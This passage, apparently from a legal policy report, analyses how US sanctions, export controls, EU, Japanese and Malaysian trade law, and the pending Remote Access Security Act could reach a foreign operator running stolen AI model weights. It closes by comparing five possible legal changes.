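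The second instrument is U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), which requires the President to report to Congress at least once a year on foreign persons who knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets. For each entity in the report, the President must impose at least five of twelve sanctions, which include blocking its property, putting it on the Entity List, cutting off bank transfers and barring Americans from investing in it. The codified version in the United States Code, published by GovInfo, has the same minimum of five.

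The table compares these with General Prohibition Ten, the export rule that comes closest to punishing use.

| | General Prohibition Ten | Order 13694, clause on receipt and use | 2022 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must have happened | An export violation connected with the weights, or a planned one | Theft of confidential information by "cyber-enabled means" | Significant theft of a US person's trade secrets on or after January 5, 2023 |
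| What the operator must know | That the export violation occurred or is coming | That someone stole the information | That it was benefiting from the theft; it is enough that it should have known |
| Harm required | None | A threat to security, foreign policy or the economy | A significant threat of the same kind |
| Main consequence | Fines, prison, loss of export privileges | Blocked property | At least five sanctions from the menu |
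| General-purpose weights stolen in December 2026 for an ordinary company | No violation | Operator can face sanctions | Operator can face sanctions |

Under General Prohibition Ten, the operator's best defense is that it did not know where the thieves were or what license they needed. Neither fact matters under the order or the 2022 Act. These sanctions also don't depend on how the weights are classified, so BIS's removal of ECCN 4E091 in November did not weaken them.

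Publishing the stolen weights would not easily end liability. If the thieves post the weights online, the EAR probably stops covering the file, and the laboratory may lose its secret from then on. But the theft has still happened, and a company that built its business on the stolen file has still benefited from it. The case would be harder to make against a student who downloaded the file a year later.

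#### The first uses

The government first used the 2022 Act on February 24, 2026, against Operation Zero, a Russian broker that had bought stolen hacking tools. According to the U.S. State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), Peter Williams, an Australian who worked for an American defense contractor, had stolen the tools, which were eight secret techniques for exploiting software flaws that nobody had yet patched. National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* reports that the State Department also sanctioned the broker's owner and a company in the United Arab Emirates that the owner had allegedly used to evade sanctions.

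The Treasury sanctioned all three under Order 13694 on the same day. Steptoe's *The Trump Administration Targets Trade Secret Theft Through First-Of-Its-Kind Sanctions* says the 2022 Act fills a longstanding gap in dealing with overseas recipients of stolen intellectual property. The case is relevant to the operator's situation because Operation Zero bought the secrets rather than breaking in to get them, and because the thief was an insider. The Treasury evidently did not think that an inside job ruled out the cyber order, although it may have relied on a clause other than the one on receipt and use.

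In the second use, on October 19, 2026, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies linked to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing AI trade secrets. The department found that one of the five, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which Ding had founded, had knowingly engaged in or benefited from the theft, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The sanctions rest on the department's own determination, so it could impose them even though a judge had dismissed the economic espionage charges against Ding and sentenced him to only 12 months.

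The other four companies were the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three firms tied to it. The department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money for an ownership stake. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies having invested and says it got no warning. If the department is right, a fairly small investor can face the same sanctions as the company that holds the secrets. If the investment never happened, the department sanctioned MiraclePlus by mistake, and the company has to ask for relief afterwards.

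Both laws can also reach the operator's suppliers. The act covers anyone who provides significant financial, material or technological support for the theft, or goods or services in support of it. The cyber order extends to foreign persons who supply goods or services in support of the use of stolen information, and that clause has no explicit knowledge requirement. A hosting company in the host country that had read the laboratory's evidence and kept the servers running would be an obvious candidate for sanctions. Under General Prohibition Ten, by contrast, the company could argue that supplying space and electricity does not "service" the weights.

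#### What sanctions would do to the operator

The two instruments let the government cut the operator off from Americans, though neither makes it a crime for the operator to run the model. If the Treasury blocked the operator's property, its American customers would have to stop paying for access, American banks would have to freeze or reject its payments, and American companies could no longer sell it software or support. The Entity List covers only items, so it would not by itself have most of these effects.

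The operator could keep its servers on and sell to customers in India and China in local currency, but the sanctions would affect its executives more personally. The 2022 Act requires the President to block the property of individuals named in the report and bar them from entering the United States, and it also covers chief executives and directors.

An American customer of a blocked operator might claim that the Berman Amendment gives them a right to import the operator's answers as informational materials. The same argument would be available under the 2022 Act, because that act takes its blocking power from IEEPA, which contains the amendment. OFAC would answer that the customer was paying a blocked company to write something new, and I think OFAC would probably win.

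The larger obstacle is that sanctions depend on political choice. The President has to name the operator and may waive the sanctions in the national interest. Steptoe notes that it is unclear what regulators will consider a "significant threat". The act also expires on January 5, 2030, unless Congress renews it.

Sanctions also risk retaliation. China's commerce ministry demanded that Washington reverse the October sanctions, and a week after they were announced it published draft rules. According to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), these would let the ministry restrict the trade, investment and travel of foreign entities that it accuses of infringing Chinese trade secrets. The ministry could apply them to an American laboratory.

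The same tools may also be used against imitations. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese companies with sanctions and Entity List designations for covert, large-scale distillation that crosses "the line into IP theft" (Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*). His wording implies that some distillation does not cross that line. An operator that trained an imitation on answers from thousands of fraudulent accounts could much more easily dispute an accusation of theft than one holding the laboratory's own weights.

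### The host country's own rules

A foreign operator must also comply with its own country's export law, and whether an answer counts as an export depends on where the server is.

#### The European Union

Suppose first that the operator's data center is in Germany. Under the EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, sending listed software or technology out of the EU electronically is an export, and so is "making available" either one in electronic form to people outside the EU. "Making available" certainly covers a file that a customer in Shanghai can download. It might also cover a program that the customer can only use on the German server, since the regulation does not specify what kind of access is enough.

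Whether letting someone query a model makes it "available" hardly matters at present for general-purpose weights, because the EU's list appears to have no entry for them. The United States created ECCN 4E091. If the EU added a similar entry, European lawyers would have to settle the question, and regulators would have a better argument from the ordinary meaning of "available" than BIS has from "release".

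The regulation also restricts some services. Technical assistance includes advice and training given electronically, and an operator may need authorization to provide it if it relates to both listed items and certain dangerous uses, including weapons of mass destruction and military uses in countries under an arms embargo. A German operator that sold an embargoed country's army a model to help maintain a listed machine tool could therefore come under the rule once the authorities told it of the military use. If it already knew, it would have to notify them.

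The brokering rules matter less to an operator that only answers queries. They cover people in the EU who arrange deals in listed items between two non-EU countries, again where certain dangerous uses are involved. A middleman in Hamburg who arranged the sale of listed chips from Singapore to an embargoed army might need authorization, but one who arranged the sale of the unlisted weights generally would not.

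#### Japan

Japan's rules contrast most directly with BIS's 2014 opinion. According to *Does letting someone use a GPU over the network count* (Hamamoto, 2026), the treatment of cloud services depends on what the provider supplies. Hamamoto, whose company sells export compliance software, quotes a Japanese trade ministry circular on the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. Under the circular, making a program on a server usable by a customer counts as a transaction to provide it, even if the customer cannot download it.

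BIS found no export in its 2014 case, but according to Hamamoto, a Japanese company that let foreigners use a controlled program on its server in the same way would need a license. Renting out bare computing power, however, appears to fall outside the Japanese act, because the servers stay in Japan and the customer receives no controlled goods or technology. Hamamoto concedes that this conclusion rests on the absence of any rule, since the Japanese government has published no equivalent of BIS's 2009 opinion.

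An operator in Osaka could probably serve foreign customers today, because the Japanese rules cover technology tied to listed goods and a general-purpose model is unlikely to qualify. If Japan listed such weights, each foreign customer's access would presumably need a license, even without a Japanese counterpart to the Remote Access Security Act.

Hamamoto also warns that technical support can itself count as providing technology. If an operator's engineers taught a foreign customer to use the model to produce a listed component, the operator would have to consider their advice separately from the model's answers.

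#### Malaysia

Malaysia is the most likely host of the three. Its Strategic Trade Act 2010 controls exports of listed items, including technology sent abroad electronically, and has provisions on brokering and on technical assistance for weapons of mass destruction. Without an entry for weights on the list, a host in Kuala Lumpur would not need a permit under the act to answer an ordinary commercial query, and would not normally need one to send the weights to Brazil.

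If Malaysia did list weights, the act would be much easier to apply to an operator who sends them to Brazil than to one who lets foreigners use them on a Malaysian server. Sending the file moves it across the border, but the act does not seem to deal expressly with remote use. Malaysian officials might adopt Japan's reading of remote use or BIS's.

The host country's trade secret law could restrict the service more than its export law could. Members of the World Trade Organization, including Malaysia, have to protect confidential business information under the TRIPS agreement on intellectual property. This includes protection against third parties who acquire the information when they know, or are grossly negligent in not knowing, that someone obtained it dishonestly. The laboratory could ask a Malaysian court to stop the operator from using the weights, and it would not have to prove that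 any query or file had crossed a border. In practice, it would have to show that the model on the operator's servers was its own, probably without access to the machines at first, and find a court willing to act before the operator moved the file elsewhere.

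## Legal changes that could close the gap

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, would let BIS control the remote use of American items as well as their movement. Its sponsors were thinking mostly of Chinese companies that rent chips, but the bill covers any kind of item, so BIS could also use it against a company that sells access to stolen weights. The Senate has not passed it.

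### What the House bill calls remote access

The U.S. House-passed text of the *Remote Access Security Act* adds a definition of "remote access" to ECRA. A test case for that definition is a customer in Shanghai who sends a query to the operator's servers in Malaysia.

The definition requires access to an item "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". The stolen weights qualify because they are of US origin, even though they are no longer on the Commerce Control List. The operator's chips usually qualify too, so BIS could write a rule about either. A rule about the chips would still apply if the thieves published the weights or the operator retrained them so heavily that they became a foreign item, whereas the weights would probably no longer meet the definition.

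The bill does not specify what "access" to weights means. The operator could argue that a customer has access only if they can open the file. That reading would make the new category largely redundant, since opening a file of controlled technology can already be a release. The bill also refers to "the use of the item", and a company that rents a chip uses it without holding or inspecting it. The law firm Baker McKenzie reads the definition as covering software that customers use online, which is close to what an API offers. The version that the House passed in 2024 was clearer because it referred to access "to use the functions of the item", words that the House left out in 2026.

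The House bill applies only if the person who gets access is a foreign person, but that person can be from any country, such as a bank in Tokyo or a company in Shanghai. Representative Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that the bill was about "foreign persons of concern" from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Hamamoto points out that the House text contains no such limit. Baumgartner seems to have been describing the Senate's bill, and a court would follow the House text.

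The definition requires access through a network connection from a place other than where the item is, but the two places can be in the same country. A customer in Kuala Lumpur who queries servers in Johor therefore has remote access, as a customer in Shanghai does. Under the present rules, it is doubtful that answering a customer in the host country is a transfer. Read literally, the definition also covers the operator's engineers when they manage the servers from an office across town, so BIS could regulate running the model as well as selling its answers.

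Finally, the Commerce Secretary must determine that the use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The June order suggests that Commerce would be willing to make this finding about a model that is good at hacking. But the laboratory's original and the stolen copy are the same model, so a finding about its use would cover the laboratory's foreign customers too. BIS would have to write its rule to exclude them, perhaps because the laboratory keeps its safeguards in place and checks who its customers are, while the operator does neither.

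The House also required that the access be "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent". A customer who reasonably believed that the operator built the model itself might meet none of these standards. If so, there was no "remote access", and the operator could argue that it provided none. BIS would answer that when it charges the operator, the operator's own state of mind is what counts. The Senate should settle this point, which the text leaves open, because operators have an incentive to keep their customers ignorant.

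### A power, and the penalties attached to it

Hamamoto shows that the bill leaves the definition of export unchanged and creates a separate category for remote access, although many accounts say it treats remote access as an export. The License Exceptions that companies rely on for exports would therefore not automatically cover remote access, and BIS would have to decide which of them to extend.

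If the bill became law, the operator could initially keep answering queries, because the bill only authorizes the President to control remote access. The Secretary would first have to make the finding, and BIS would then have to write a rule specifying which access needs a license. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed of the risk, the method and the likely effect on the American economy, but it would not need their approval.

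The bill amends ECRA's penalty section so that penalties could apply both to people who remotely access an item and to people who provide the access. Baker McKenzie expects that BIS could bring cases against foreign companies as well as American ones. The bill does not change the state of mind that prosecutors must prove for a crime, so negligence alone would not lead to a prison sentence.

A breach would also trigger General Prohibition Ten, which nobody mentioned in the House debate. If the operator sold access to the customer in Shanghai without a required license, BIS could treat the sale as the export violation that the worked case otherwise lacks. The operator could then no longer lawfully store or run the weights, and a cloud company that knew of the sale could no longer lawfully host them.

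Even so, the House bill leaves out some of the operator's customers. A software firm in Texas is not a foreign person, so it could keep buying the stolen model's answers. The Shanghai branch of an American bank probably could too, because a branch is part of the American company. If the operator sold only to Americans, the only remote access within the bill's definition would be its own engineers' connections. The government would have to stop those sales by other means, such as sanctions on companies that use stolen secrets. The Texas firm could not safely resell the service to a foreign buyer in Shanghai, though, because that buyer would still be reaching the weights through a network.

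### Why the Senate's version would miss the operator

The Senate's bill, S. 3519, has the same name and many of the same amendments, but its definition is much narrower. U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) requires the item to be "included on the Commerce Control List". The weights of a general-purpose model have not been on the list since BIS removed ECCN 4E091 in November 2026, so access to them falls outside the bill. The entry was still formally in force when Senator McCormick introduced the bill in December 2025.

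Restoring the entry would not be enough, because the Senate's bill covers access only through a "cloud infrastructure service", which it defines using the standards institute NIST's definition of Infrastructure as a Service. Under that definition, customers rent processing power, storage or networks and can run software of their choice on them. The operator's API customers do neither, so under the bill they would not have remote access to the weights, or to the chips, which are on the list. The think tank IAPS argues in its paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that this definition is too narrow and recommends expanding it.

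The Senate also limits the users to "foreign persons of concern", meaning the governments of certain countries (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to McCormick's office), companies based in or owned from those countries, and people under those governments' jurisdiction. The user must be outside the United States, so a Chinese engineer in California is not covered. The Secretary must also find that the use of the item "has demonstrated" a serious risk, which is a harder test than the House's "could pose". A laboratory whose newest model was just stolen could describe what the model might do, but might have no example of harm. The power would also expire after ten years.

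The worked case would fit if the operator belonged to a company in Beijing and rented its chips from a cloud company in Singapore. The operator would then itself be a foreign person of concern using listed items through cloud infrastructure, and the Secretary could require a license for the rental, whether or not the model was stolen.

### The bill in December 2026

The House passed an earlier version by voice vote in September 2024, but it died in the Senate Banking Committee. The present House bill went to the same committee after the January vote, in which every Democrat who voted supported it and 22 Republicans opposed it. According to Hamamoto, the Senate had taken no action on S. 3519 by October. Any bill that has not become law when the present Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Judging by the House vote, the next Senate would be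 friendlier to the bill, since Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November.

A narrower measure may pass first. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that on December 3 the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defense act. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, includes language backed by McCormick against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the updated bill would permanently ban both this remote use and sales of the most advanced chips to China, while Eastland describes the sales ban as lasting at least 18 months. Congress has passed a defense act every year for half a century, so the measure has a good chance of passing. But as both accounts describe it, the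 measure controls chips. It would limit an operator with large Chinese customers, much as section 744.24 does, but would not affect the operator's right to hold the weights.

### What a pending bill says about the power BIS has now

Opponents of the June order or the November chip rule can cite the bill to argue that Congress would not need to give BIS power over remote access if BIS already had it. Representative Lawler, who wrote the House bill, told the House that the controls, as written, "do not apply to remote access of items". Hamamoto recounts that in October 2023 a commenter asked BIS whether rented computing power undermined its chip controls, given its own cloud opinions. BIS replied that it shared the concern and was still considering a regulatory response, but it did not withdraw the opinions.

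Lawmakers often legislate to remove doubt, so the bill does not necessarily mean that BIS lacks authority over cloud access now. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote in its February *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) that ECRA "does not explicitly authorize" control of cloud access. That wording leaves room for an implied power. IAPS says that the bill would "clarify" BIS's authority. The Supreme Court also warned in *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV* (1990) against interpreting an old statute based on a later proposal that never became law.

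The reply is right that what members of Congress believed in 2026 is poor evidence of what ECRA meant in 2018. But the argument that ECRA does not grant the power rests on the act's definition of an item, which leaves out services, and on BIS's published opinions, so it does not depend on the bill. The bill is also weaker evidence about models than about chips, since the speakers in the House talked mainly about rented computing power.

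If Congress enacted the Senate's version, a court might conclude that Congress had considered the whole subject and chosen to grant power over infrastructure only. BIS would then find it harder to argue that ECRA had let it control API access all along.

### The arguments over the bill

Representative Huizenga, who supports closing the gap, told the House, "You can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that at least eleven Chinese entities linked to the state have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries, and that none of this breaks American law. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) states that closing the gap requires cloud providers to check who their customers are.

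Remote access is more like possession for chips than for models. A company that rents a thousand chips can train the same model on them as a company that owns them, but an API customer gets less than someone who holds the weights. For some uses, though, such as finding flaws in software, the model's answers are enough.

Nobody spoke against the bill on the House floor, and Hamamoto finds almost no organized opposition on record. Objections come mostly from companies and their lawyers. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* says the bill could seriously disrupt cloud companies' compliance work, which for nearly twenty years has rested on the understanding that selling computing power is not an export. In *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026), Freshfields expects significant consequences for data centers. Nvidia has told customers that they and Nvidia could face legal action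 if Chinese companies access its chips through data centers abroad, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

A former congressman makes a broader argument in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an article on the three chip bills in the defense act. In 1998 he voted for the law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then built a supply chain without American parts and advertised "ITAR-free" satellites. He fears the same will happen with AI and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

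If a broad rule under the House bill required every foreign customer of an American laboratory to get a license, many would move to models that the US government cannot switch off. This is a serious objection to a broad rule, but it has little force against one confined to stolen copies. Customers who leave the operator of a stolen copy because of the narrower rule may well go back to the laboratory.

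The 2024 version of the bill covered only listed items and named the kinds of risk that would justify control. The 2026 version dropped both limits, which is why it could cover stolen weights at all. Hamamoto says that the bill has become narrower each time it has moved. That is true of the fault requirement and the Secretary's finding, both of which the House added in 2026, but not of the two limits it dropped.

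In June, Representatives Gottheimer and Moolenaar introduced a milder proposal, the Cloud Security Act, under which cloud providers could voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). An operator that bought stolen weights will not report itself, but a cloud company that rented servers to the operator might report it if the company learned what was on them.

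### Listing weights again

BIS created ECCN 4E091 in January 2025 without a new act of Congress, and it could do the same again. In the worked case, a license requirement for exporting the weights to Malaysia would help mainly because intruders who copied them out without a license would violate the EAR. General Prohibition Ten would then cover everyone who knowingly stored, ran, hosted or financed the copy, and BIS would not have to claim that a query is an export.

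The entry would need a better threshold than the last one, which missed many leading models. BIS could start at 10^25 training operations, but better algorithms would make that figure outdated too. A threshold based on what the model can do, such as how well it finds security flaws, would stay useful longer. But a thief or a cloud company could not easily tell whether a given model file met it.

Exceptions would need equal care, because a hacker needs authorization only where an ordinary exporter would. If BIS exempted exports to companies in friendly countries, as it partly did in 2025, a thief who sold the weights to such a company might claim the exemption. BIS could prevent this by limiting every exception to exports that the weights' owner has consented to.

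With an entry in place, BIS could also attach conditions to the licenses it granted. For example, it could let a laboratory run its model in a partner's data center in Malaysia on condition that the partner gives no access to named users, such as the Southeast Asian companies that BIS added to the Entity List on November 23. Hamamoto notes that a January 2026 rule already requires some chip exporters to list their intended remote users in specified countries, so the method is familiar.

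These terms would bind the laboratory and its partner. They would not apply to an operator that never had a license, but they could apply to a former partner that had kept the file. A partner that sold access to a named user would breach its license, and the weights on its servers would then be involved in a violation.

The entry would not apply retroactively. If intruders took the weights in December 2026 and BIS listed them in March 2027, the theft would still not violate the EAR. The operator could keep running its copy and would need a license only to send the file to someone else.

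### Making use a release

BIS wrote the definition of "release", so it could try to change that definition without Congress. It could use the 2024 bill's wording to say that a foreign person who uses a model's functions over a network has received a release of its weights. That would turn the theory behind the June order into a published rule, and operators could no longer claim that they had no notice.

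On its own, the change would do little to restrict the operator, because EAR99 weights can go to ordinary companies in China without a license. It would matter only if the weights were also on the Commerce Control List or the user were restricted, and it would not cover customers in the host country who are citizens of that country.

Lawful providers would bear a far greater burden. Any use of a listed American model by a foreign user would count as a release, including use by the laboratory's own foreign staff in California. With more time than Anthropic had in June, laboratories could build checks to tell foreign users from Americans, but a university with students from sixty countries would still have to identify each person using the model.

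A court might reject a BIS interpretation of "release" that covers remote inference. Federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and giving someone an answer is far from what "releasing technology" ordinarily means. The House bill inserts "or remote access" after "the release" in ECRA's statement of policy, which suggests that its drafters considered them different. If the aim is to control use, it is better for Congress to say so in the statute than for BIS to stretch the meaning of "release."

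### A license requirement for running stolen weights

BIS could instead model a rule on section 744.24, which controls chips according to what a data center does with them. The new rule would require a license to send advanced chips to a data center that the sender knows runs weights taken without the owner's permission, or to knowingly switch chips already there to running such weights. It would apply even if the weights were not on any list and the theft did not violate the EAR.

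Such a rule would cover customers that the House bill leaves out, because it would apply to running the model, whether the answers went to Shanghai, Kuala Lumpur or Texas. It should not copy the threshold of 12 million TPP, though. The model with a trillion weights runs on two servers of eight H100s, which together have about 250,000 TPP, or roughly a fiftieth of that threshold.

Theft would be hard to prove. A chip distributor can ask a data center where its customers are based, but nobody will admit that a model is stolen. Someone would have to decide whether it was, and competitors would be tempted to accuse one another, especially over models trained on another model's answers. BIS could limit the rule to operators it names in a public notice after reviewing the laboratory's evidence, as it did with aircraft flown to Russia. Suppliers would then know whom to refuse, and honest data centers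 would have no new questions to ask.

Without that limit, a theft rule would also burden companies that rent out bare machines and cannot see what their tenants run. One tenant's stolen file could tie up chips that a bank had accepted as security. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders that the November rule can already affect project delivery, customer revenue and the value of collateral.

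BIS would also have to explain why export controls are the right tool. ECRA's statement of policy allows controls only as far as national security or foreign policy requires, and a trade secret can be valuable without mattering to either. A rule limited to models with dangerous abilities would be easier to defend than one that protected every laboratory's property. For chips already in place, BIS would again depend on its claim that a change of use is a transfer, which a court may reject.

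### Matching rules abroad

Only the host country's government can send police into the operator's data center. It could add model weights to its export control list, require a license for remote use, as Japan does for controlled programs, or make it an offense to knowingly run stolen weights. Any of these changes would bind the operator no matter where its chips, staff or customers come from.

Some of these options would hurt host governments more than others. Carnegie reports that the largest cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that much of the capacity will serve Chinese customers on contracts of five to seven years. A general ban on remote access would endanger that business, while a law against running stolen weights would do the host almost no harm and might reassure foreign laboratories that want to put their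 models there.

Even Japan, whose rules go further than BIS's opinions, is moving slowly. Hamamoto reports that in January 2026 a government panel proposed protecting data held in data centers, but warned against burdening the construction of those centers. A 2024 trade ministry report on export controls did not mention remote access or the cloud.

Washington can press other countries to act. The Match Act, another of the three bills in the defense package, would have American officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking tools and then apply American controls abroad. Congress could use the same method for weights. The pressure would have to cover many countries because weights are easy to move. If only Malaysia acted, the operator could send the weights to a partner in another country, usually without needing a license under the current EAR.

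### The five changes compared

The table assumes that BIS writes rules under the House bill, and that the weights are those of a general-purpose closed model.

| Change | Acts of the worked case that it reaches | Must Congress act? | Whom it binds | Cost to lawful cloud business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act, House text | Answering foreign customers, including those in the host country; running and supplying as well, once an unlicensed sale is a known violation | Yes, and then BIS must write rules | Foreign users and anyone who provides them with access | Depends on the rules; high if they cover all foreign users of American models |
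| Weights back on the list, with license terms on hosted access | The theft and any second copy; running and supplying too, if the theft came after the listing and those involved know of the violation | No | Laboratories, their licensed partners, thieves, and those who knowingly deal with an unlawful copy | Moderate: licenses to place weights abroad, but none for ordinary API customers |
| "Release" to include use of a model | Answering customers abroad, if a list entry or a restricted user triggers a license | Arguably; BIS could try alone | The operator, every American provider, and employers of foreign staff | Very high |
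| End-use control on running stolen weights | Running the copy, and so every answer; the supply of chips | Probably not | Chip suppliers and data center owners and operators | Low if BIS names the operators, otherwise considerable |
| Matching rules in host countries | Running, answering, sending a second copy and local supply, depending on the law | No, but foreign legislatures must | Everyone in the host country | Low for a law aimed at theft, high for one aimed at remote access |

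A new list entry is the most useful change that BIS can make alone to address future thefts. It would leave ordinary API sales untouched and, through General Prohibition Ten, reach the people who keep a stolen model running. It would come too late for copies already abroad. The end-use control would do more about those copies, because it depends on what the data center is doing now. A host country willing to enforce its own law would also do more.

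The House bill would also reach a copy already abroad, and it is the only American measure of the five that deals with a foreign customer's access directly and on firm legal ground. But it was drafted for chips, and most of the people it could affect have had no dealings with anyone who stole a model. If Congress wants the bill to cover stolen models, it could add one sentence defining access to weights to include the use of a running model, and another letting BIS exempt access the owner has authorized. The Senate would have to accept these additions, and its own version currently excludes both the weights and the API.
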